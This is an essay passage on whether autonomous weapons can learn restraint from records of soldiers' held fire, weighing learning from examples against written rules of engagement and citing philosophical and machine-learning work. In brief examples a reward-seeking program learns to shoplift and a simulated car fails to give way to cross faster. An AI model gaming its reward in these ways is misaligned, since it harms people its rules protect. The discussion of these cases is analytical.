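She also has to guess what the machine is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that she decides before seeing its action, because a robot cannot check every movement with her first. If she expects it to keep watching and it fires, her silence meant only that she approved of watching. A weapon could reduce this problem by announcing each shot a few seconds ahead, but not when someone is already shooting at the soldiers it is protecting.

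Real supervisors also intervene late. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the machine's action at the moment of a recorded takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) likewise found that many corrections came very late and depended on what the robot had done earlier. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a distracted supervisor who reacts only to critical errors, or not at all.

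Software can allow for some of this. A method in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) kept working in simulated tasks when takeovers came a fixed number of steps late, and when many were missing or mistaken. But those tasks consist of long runs of small movements, so a late correction still falls near the mistake. A shot is a single act with no gradual decline before it, so if a supervisor needs three seconds to notice the child, the record will show the launch as approved.

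Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study that found a strong aversion to military algorithms, especially where collateral damage was high, rather than the excessive trust that people often worry will let bad decisions through. A supervisor who distrusts the machine will cancel shots that she would have taken herself. Her vetoes would then partly reflect her distrust, and the machine would learn to be more restrained than she is, which may be tolerable near a school but not during an ambush.

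In simulations by Spencer and colleagues, the program also had almost nothing to learn from when its supervisor rarely stepped in. The researchers expect the method to work when the supervisor is consistent, but they acknowledge that the supervisor must still stay alert.

The supervisor's silence also cannot show whether the machine held fire for the right reason. If it held fire only because the targeting laser was off, the supervisor sees it spare a family and has no reason to object. This method also misses restraint beyond what is "good enough", because a supervisor who would have let the man go might not override a machine that lawfully shot him.

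### Writing it down at the time

Commanders could instead have soldiers record their decisions to hold fire during real operations. Civil aviation does something similar with near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system in which American pilots and controllers describe incidents, including many that ended harmlessly. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

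The system has lasted because people can admit mistakes without ruining their careers. But NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A voluntary log of held fire could supply detailed examples, but for the same reason it could not show how often soldiers hold fire.

Some police forces record every time an officer points a gun at someone, whether or not the officer fires. These records have given researchers a comparison group for shootings. Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, compared 207 shootings by Dallas police with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns but did not fire. Officers held fire in 89 percent of all these incidents. The best predictors of a shooting were an armed suspect and an injured officer.

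Worrall (2017), in *Exploring bias in police shooting decisions with real shoot/don't shoot cases*, used a balanced mix of shoot and don't-shoot cases and found that Black suspects were about a third as likely to be shot as others. Wheeler, in *Work on Shootings in Dallas Published*, calls these comparison cases the main innovation of both studies.

The Dallas figure is similar to the 93 percent in the survey of officers about holding fire, but that survey counted only situations in which a shot seemed lawful. Officers often draw a gun as a precaution, before anything justifies a shot, so in some of the 1,702 incidents the officer must have had no justified shot to withhold.

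The rate of shooting also depends on how readily officers draw. An officer who draws on 200 people and shoots two has a tenth the rate of one who draws on 20 and shoots two, but he may be quicker to draw rather than more restrained. This could also explain the finding about Black suspects. If officers drew on them more readily, the rate would be lower even if the officers were no more reluctant to fire.

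The predictors also don't translate well to a machine. An officer may learn only after the shooting whether the suspect was actually armed, and a drone has no officer aboard to be injured.

Armed forces could still copy the idea. A soldier on patrol already has his rifle in his hands, so there is no moment of drawing it to record, but an aircraft crew has to arm a missile before launching it. Software could log each time a crew armed a missile without launching it, and prompt the crew for a one-line explanation. That would be a far better denominator than the number of sorties. But the log would miss every crew that decided against firing before arming a missile, and those may include the most restrained crews.

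The most ambitious proposal was to honor soldiers for holding fire. In mid-April 2010, according to USNI Blog, the British general Nick Carter, who commanded NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, suggested recognizing soldiers for "courageous restraint". Civilian deaths had risen over the previous year despite pressure on commanders to reduce them. A NATO spokesman, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *“Courageous Restraint” Medal* (2010), said that troops sometimes refrained from lethal force at risk to themselves, and that this took discipline and courage not much different from those shown in the combat actions that earn medals.

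The reaction was often hostile. An editorial in The Washington Times (2010) said the message seemed to be that American troops had a natural urge to slaughter civilians, and pointed out that medals for saving lives already existed. By July, a circulating email claimed that soldiers were already receiving the medal, many posthumously. Snopes rated the claim false. National Review reports that General Stanley McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, thought such restraint deserved recognition but did not want a new medal for it.

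The citations would have been more useful to a learner than the medals, because a citation has to describe what the soldier faced, what he could have done and why he held back. That is nearly everything missing from a fire log. But there would have been few citations, all about soldiers who took a serious risk. A drone crew that spared a man while safe in a ground station would not have qualified, nor would a soldier who held fire out of ordinary decency on a quiet road.

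Rewards also change what people write. Suppose crews hold fire 100 times in a year, report every case, and spend another 900 watches with nothing to shoot at. If they write up only 5 percent of those empty watches as restraint, 45 of the 145 reports are false, or nearly a third. The false reports might also be the most vivid, because crews can make up any details they like. Restraint is harder to verify than the captures for which Ukraine awards points, since a capture produces a prisoner.

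Soldiers also have reasons to hide real restraint. If a soldier records that he had a fighter in his sights and let him go, the decision will look terrible if the fighter kills someone the next day. To keep the log honest, soldiers would need protection from punishment for what they report, as in aviation, and there should be no prizes for restraint. Auditors could check a random sample of entries against video and weapon status, which would expose a claim to have spared a man who was never there, but they could not check the reason the soldier gave. Interviewers have methods for helping commanders reconstruct their reasoning after an incident, but these also depend on what the person remembers and is willing to admit.

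Even a well-run log would depend on soldiers noticing that they had made a decision. The men who spared the girl with the goats did not argue or arm a weapon, and if a form had asked them to list the people they had considered shooting that day, they might well have left it blank.

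## What written rules supply that records cannot, and what they miss

Suppose crews logged every shot they passed up, experienced soldiers judged the scenes that nobody logged, and a machine trained on all of this predicted almost perfectly when a soldier would fire. The argument against learning from conduct would lose its first two steps and much of its third. Its conclusion, that records of conduct cannot replace articulated rules, might still be true, because armed forces use rules for more than predicting what soldiers will do.

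The conclusion could also be misleading even if every premise holds, because the premises show that records leave things out but don't show that rules supply them. The patrol's refusal to shoot the girl with the goats appears in neither the strike logs nor the laws of war.

### What rules do besides predict conduct

Arnold and colleagues argued against relying on inverse reinforcement learning alone, because a machine that learns by watching cannot control what its teachers do and may never see the right action in some situations. They say norms exist partly so that nobody has to go through forbidden situations to learn about them. A recruit can learn from one sentence not to shoot a man who has surrendered, without first seeing someone shoot a prisoner.

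A rule can also show that an example is bad. Arnold and colleagues imagine a program in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it. Getting caught shoplifting carries a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket leaves the program 30 ahead, while stealing it is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below 30 percent. An ordinary reward-seeking program would then learn to steal. A second program that inferred its values from watching the first would learn the same thing, because nothing in the demonstrations marks them as theft.

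Written rules also supply reasons. Someone standing in line can explain his behavior by saying that this is what he learned standing in line means, that he wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. A model that has only copied people can give little more than the first answer. If an officer asks why a weapon held fire, "the man had dropped his rifle and raised his hands" is a reason the officer can check against the video, while "crews usually held fire in scenes like this" only describes the training data.

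The same norm can lead people to opposite actions, so a learner that compared only the actions would find disagreement. In Arnold and colleagues' example, one person who sees somebody in pain calls a nurse, while another rushes over to hold the sufferer's hand. Similarly, one drone crew might keep its drone above a surrendering soldier until ground troops arrive, while another flies its drone away at once.

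Rules are also easier to correct. If a weapon fires on a man carrying a wounded friend, a lawyer can draft an amendment that afternoon, and commanders can read it before it takes effect. To correct a model that copies soldiers' decisions, engineers have to find or invent suitable examples, retrain the model and check that its behavior hasn't changed in other situations.

Inquiries also ask what else the attacker could have done. Rules have a smaller advantage here than Arnold and colleagues suggest, because engineers can erase a child from an image, run a trained model again and see whether it now fires. This test shows what would have changed the decision, but not which alternatives the model compared or why it rejected them, and a model trained to copy soldiers' decisions may not have compared any.

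A programmer need not write every rule by hand. Arnold and colleagues think that hard-coding all of morality is intractable, and they would let machines learn norms from spoken instructions or from behavior, as norm inference in temporal logic attempts to do. They conclude that a machine should store its norms explicitly, however it acquired them. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that records are useless.

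### What the attacker expected

A machine can't meet the requirements of the law of war just by matching soldiers' behavior. Under the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if it may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. Planners must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

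In a hypothetical case, two crews each destroy a truck full of rockets, and each blast kills two people asleep behind a wall. One crew had watched the place for an hour, seen nobody, and expected no civilian deaths. The other crew never looked. The fire logs are identical, yet the first attack was probably lawful and the second may well have been unlawful. A model trained to reproduce the launches would learn the same thing from both crews, and would not learn to check for civilians before firing.

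Engineers could add a component that estimates civilian harm before each shot and stores the estimate for investigators. They would still need to decide how much harm is excessive, because the protocol gives no number. The rule requires the attacker to consider whether the harm would be excessive, but leaves much of the answer to judgment.

The machine may not have to do the judging. *A case for “killer robots”* describes a reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri that a machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander sends it only where it can recognize conditions that make an attack permissible. A commander can predict fairly well what an anti-radar drone will hit over open sea, but much less well over a village, because a family can arrive after the launch.

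Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, told a United Nations meeting that autonomous weapons exercise administrative power over individuals without proper discretion. If he is right, good rules are not enough by themselves, because whoever wrote them made the decision before seeing the person targeted.

### The argument that judgment cannot be written down

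Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that judgment is hard to program. Human Rights Watch (2016) concludes from this difficulty that fully autonomous weapons would probably be unable to comply reliably with the law. Better engineering might one day answer that objection. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that no engineering could answer, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument like this:

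1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his coauthors spend little time on the first premise, which comes from how people build computers to follow step-by-step instructions. For the second, they draw on John McDowell, who argued in a 1979 essay that the best generalizations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought that any code, however subtle, would run into cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all. Other philosophers keep the principles but say that a person needs judgment to apply them, in which case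 nobody could build judgment out of principles alone.

Graff (2024), who accepts much of McDowell's view, argues that moral judgment resists codification because a rule has to mention features that can occur more than once, while some of what matters morally is unique, such as the history of a particular friendship. He imagines a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert the family depends on how well the patient can decide for himself and on how overbearing the family is. A rule could tell the robot to call relatives who show appropriate concern, but another rule couldn't define that concern, because people show it in too many ways, such as by their tone of voice or how often they visit.

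This explanation fits weapons less well than care homes, because soldiers rarely have a personal history with the people in their sights. Graff thinks machines may suit some public decisions in which officials ought to be impersonal. His example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees. But he would keep machines out of areas where officials need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Some journalists and members of parliament partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms instead of the facts of each case.

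Soldiers sometimes hold fire because an order forbids the shot, which is quite like triage. They also hold fire when no rule requires it, and the Dutch parents needed this kind of discretionary restraint from the tax office.

The second premise can be a problem for weapons even if it isn't true of all morality. The girl's case alone shows that applying the law mechanically can seem wrong to a whole patrol. If McDowell is right, no series of amendments would close such gaps, and rules of engagement translated into formal logic would have exactly the same ones. People who want machines to learn from conduct would then be right that written rules leave something out, but it wouldn't follow that conduct can teach a machine what is missing.

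### Whether examples escape the argument

The obvious objection to the first premise is that a machine can extract moral principles from sample cases, since in machine learning the programmer writes only the instructions for finding patterns. Philosophical Disquisitions raises this objection and criticizes Purves and his coauthors for ignoring machine learning. It also mentions brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software without anyone having to state its principles.

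Their paper gives one reason for pessimism that would also apply to machines that learn. Judgment without rules might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until the two agree, and they think no programmed machine can have whichever one is required. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer working through discrete instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. That argument is much less persuasive than it once was. Neural networks also work through instructions, mostly arithmetic ones, yet they have learned to recognize faces and write fluent prose, two tasks for which nobody could write exhaustive rules.

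Purves and his coauthors admit they may be wrong, but say that if they are right, their argument applies to every possible machine. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that both premises rest on very uncertain metaphysics, and that claims about what AI can never do tend not to last.

Graff's better argument against learning from examples comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. People mostly continue them alike because they share a biology and an upbringing, and a machine shares neither. Suppose the care robot seems to have learned from examples to stop its patient buying food containing gluten. It may instead have learned to stop him buying anything that looks like bread, and nobody would notice until gluten-free bread appeared in the shops. Similarly, a network that correctly labels a picture as a panda can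 switch to "gibbon" after changes to the picture that no person would notice.

A weapon trained on soldiers' judgments could go wrong in the same way. If it spares two men carrying a stretcher, it may have learned to spare wounded people, or only to spare pairs of men with something long between them. Both rules fit the examples, but the second would fail to protect a casualty whom two men carry in a blanket.

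Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that practical wisdom is by definition neither rule-based nor generalization-based. If so, a machine that generalizes from examples lacks it, however much training it gets. That would settle whether the machine is virtuous in Aristotle's sense, but a commander still wouldn't know how often it shoots the wrong person.

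Graff concedes that a learned system could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do. He cites an early experiment in which a network trained on 60 college students' moral intuitions extended them to new cases with some accuracy. But he worries that we could not know in advance that a system was reliable. When we correct a person, her reply gives us some idea of whether she has understood, but when a network goes wrong, he says, we can only train it on more examples and hope that this fixes the problem.

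Language models have weakened part of this objection, since an officer can now tell a model in words what it got wrong and ask it to explain its decision. But its explanation is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. This definition is easier to test, because testers could vary those features and check the responses, even in a machine that never had a childhood. But even if the machine passed a long run of tests, some chance of a wrongful shot would remain, and the testers would have to consider the casualty in the blanket.

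### Rules as the limit and learning as a veto

Arnold and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, letting a program pursue rewards only through actions that respect its norms as far as possible. In their example, a program on a 3-by-3 grid can reach either of two goals, and a norm forbids the easier one. The program learns to go to the easier goal unless it is given the norm, in which case it learns a route to the other.

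In a stricter version for weapons, rules would define which shots the machine may ever take, and a model trained on soldiers' judgments could only cancel some of those shots. However bad its training data, the model could never authorize a shot that the rules forbid.

Suppose the data include a year in which crews wrongly fired on ambulances. The learned model would not block a shot at an ambulance, but the rule protecting medical vehicles would. Now suppose the girl walks past with her radio. The rules allow the shot, and since nobody like her appears in the data, the model may not block it either, in which case the machine fires. This design protects against bad examples but cannot supply missing ones. Where a person might spare a lawful target out of pity, the machine will do so only if somebody has already built that restraint into the veto.

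| Case | Rules | Learned model | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, after training on wrongful strikes | Forbid | No objection | Holds fire |
| Girl with a radio, nobody like her in the data | Allow | No objection | Fires |
| The same girl, after soldiers have judged similar scenes | Allow | Objects | Holds fire |
| Gunmen shooting from an ambulance, under a rule with no exceptions | Forbid | No objection | Holds fire, and soldiers may die |

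The protection also depends on what the machine can recognize. A rule about ambulances does nothing if the machine mistakes an ambulance for a truck, and the software that recognizes vehicles is itself trained. Suppose that software misses 2 percent of ambulances, and the learned veto would let through 10 percent of shots at them. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen for 2 ambulances in 1,000. If both components rely on the same dusty image, the veto may fail whenever recognition does, and both failures would then happen for 20 in 1,000.

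Graff dismisses hybrids of rules and learning in a footnote. He argues that if rules constrain what the machine has learned, it inherits their rigidity, and if learning can override the rules, it inherits the unreliability of learning. A one-way veto, which lets learning block a shot the rules allow but never permit one they forbid, keeps only part of that rigidity. It can tighten rules that are too loose but can't loosen rules that are too strict, so the machine may hold fire while somebody dies. That is probably a good trade-off for a drone hunting one man and a worse one for a weapon guarding a convoy.

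Researchers have started to build filters of this kind. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that carries a package across a narrow bridge among wandering people, who may fall or be pushed into the water. A person on the bridge is a reason to wait, and a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue. If the robot can't do both, the rescue takes priority. At each step the software works out which reasons apply, sets aside any that a stronger one defeats, and removes every action that doesn't fit the duties the remaining reasons create.

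The robot can start with an incomplete list of reasons. When it violates a duty, a judge, who can be a person, tells it what it should have done and why, and the software revises its reasons. This kind of data is very attractive for teaching restraint. A correction such as "You should have held fire, because she is a child" gives the reason, which video of a held shot leaves out. Baum and colleagues left evaluating their design to later work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) pursues the same approach, with agents that infer obligations from reasons they have learned and are then bound by those obligations.

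When somebody is drowning, the robot's filter removes waiting from its options. If a weapon had a duty to protect a patrol, the same kind of filter could remove holding fire and leave only the shot. A military version would need to work purely as a veto on firing, so the learned part may contain only reasons to hold fire, and holding fire must always remain an option.

In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) tested a different combination of written rules and unwritten norms on a simulated car crossing a busy junction. The rules were the speed limit and the right of way. The car learned the norms, such as how sharply to accelerate, from simulated human drivers.

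| Norms the car had | Time to cross | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers, for comparison | About 22 seconds | Slowed and gave way |
| Written rules only | About 15 seconds | Legal, but accelerated very abruptly |
| Learned norms only | About 16 seconds | Accelerated like a person, then failed to give way |
| Both | About 22 seconds | Statistically indistinguishable from the human drivers |

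The car with only learned norms is the most instructive case for weapons. The drivers it learned from had stopped at the junction, but their behavior didn't show that giving way mattered more than accelerating gently. The car received a higher reward for crossing quickly, so it failed to give way. Soldiers' records have the same defect, since holding fire looks identical whether the soldier had a grave legal reason or a mild preference.

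In HAVA the written rules are absolute, but the program can break a learned norm. Doing so lowers its reputation score, which reduces its rewards until it has behaved well for a while. On a grid with a lawn that people avoid out of politeness, the route straight across scored 86 and the polite route 67 when reputation recovered in four steps. When recovery took nine steps, crossing any of the lawn scored 27 at best, and the polite route scored higher. A weapon built this way would override soldiers' scruples if the target were valuable enough. Soldiers sometimes do that too, as when a man with a child beside him is about to shoot at a patrol, but an engineer would set the weapon's penalty for doing so.

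Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish antisocial legal behavior from social legal behavior, because it treats anything in the data that complies with the rules as acceptable, however rare. If 99 patrols spare a child with a radio and one lawfully shoots her, the method would count the shooting as acceptable. The researchers suggest taking frequency into account, which would help in this case but not where patrols are evenly divided.

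### Copied mercy

If armed forces did collect the missing judgments, a machine trained on them might let the girl pass. A copying model would do so only because similar scenes were labeled "hold", so by the definition used for soldiers it would have only the outward pattern of restraint. A machine like Baum and colleagues' robot would come closer to restraint because it would rule out the shot on the grounds that she is a child, though it would feel no pity for her.

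*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a behavioral test of whether an artificial agent acts for the right reason. The researchers increase what the agent must give up to help someone and see whether it still helps. They then need to do the same with a morally neutral act, because an agent that persists in both cases may just be inflexible. They had run only the first half of the test on their own agents and suspected the agents would fail the second.

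The test would suit a weapon in a simulator. Officers could place a child next to an armed man and steadily raise the man's value as a target, then repeat the series with a parked bicycle in place of the child. If the machine holds fire at every value when the child is there but eventually fires when the bicycle is, it is responding to the child. If it never fires in either series, it may only be repeating its last action.

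Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that just war requires combatants to act for the right reasons, which no machine can do even if it behaves perfectly. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly without being moved by moral reasons, and most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers. They grant that other considerations could outweigh this objection. One such consideration is accuracy. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier of sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. It is hard to justify the soldier's extra mistakes to their victims by saying that the soldier meant well.

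*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons may be morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a weapon can't make genuine decisions without being responsible for them, so it is either a real agent, with responsibilities and perhaps rights, or a human institution in physical form. If it is an institution, any mercy in how it operates is its designers' mercy. For example, an officer who orders that a machine must never fire on children, even when the law allows it, has exercised a kind of restraint months in advance.

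Most of this debate is about killing. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that when soldiers give up their right not to be targeted, they give it up only to other people, who can grasp the value of a life. If they are right, a soldier killed by a machine suffers a wrong that he would not suffer if an enemy rifleman killed him. No such wrong arises when the machine leaves someone alone, because sparing a life requires no special permission.

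The girl gets home whether a patrol spares her out of pity or a machine spares her because she matches a pattern. The difference could matter the next morning, if she comes back in a long coat and without the goats. Soldiers who spared her because she was a child would spare her again, and the machine might too, unless it had learned to recognize the goats instead of the child.
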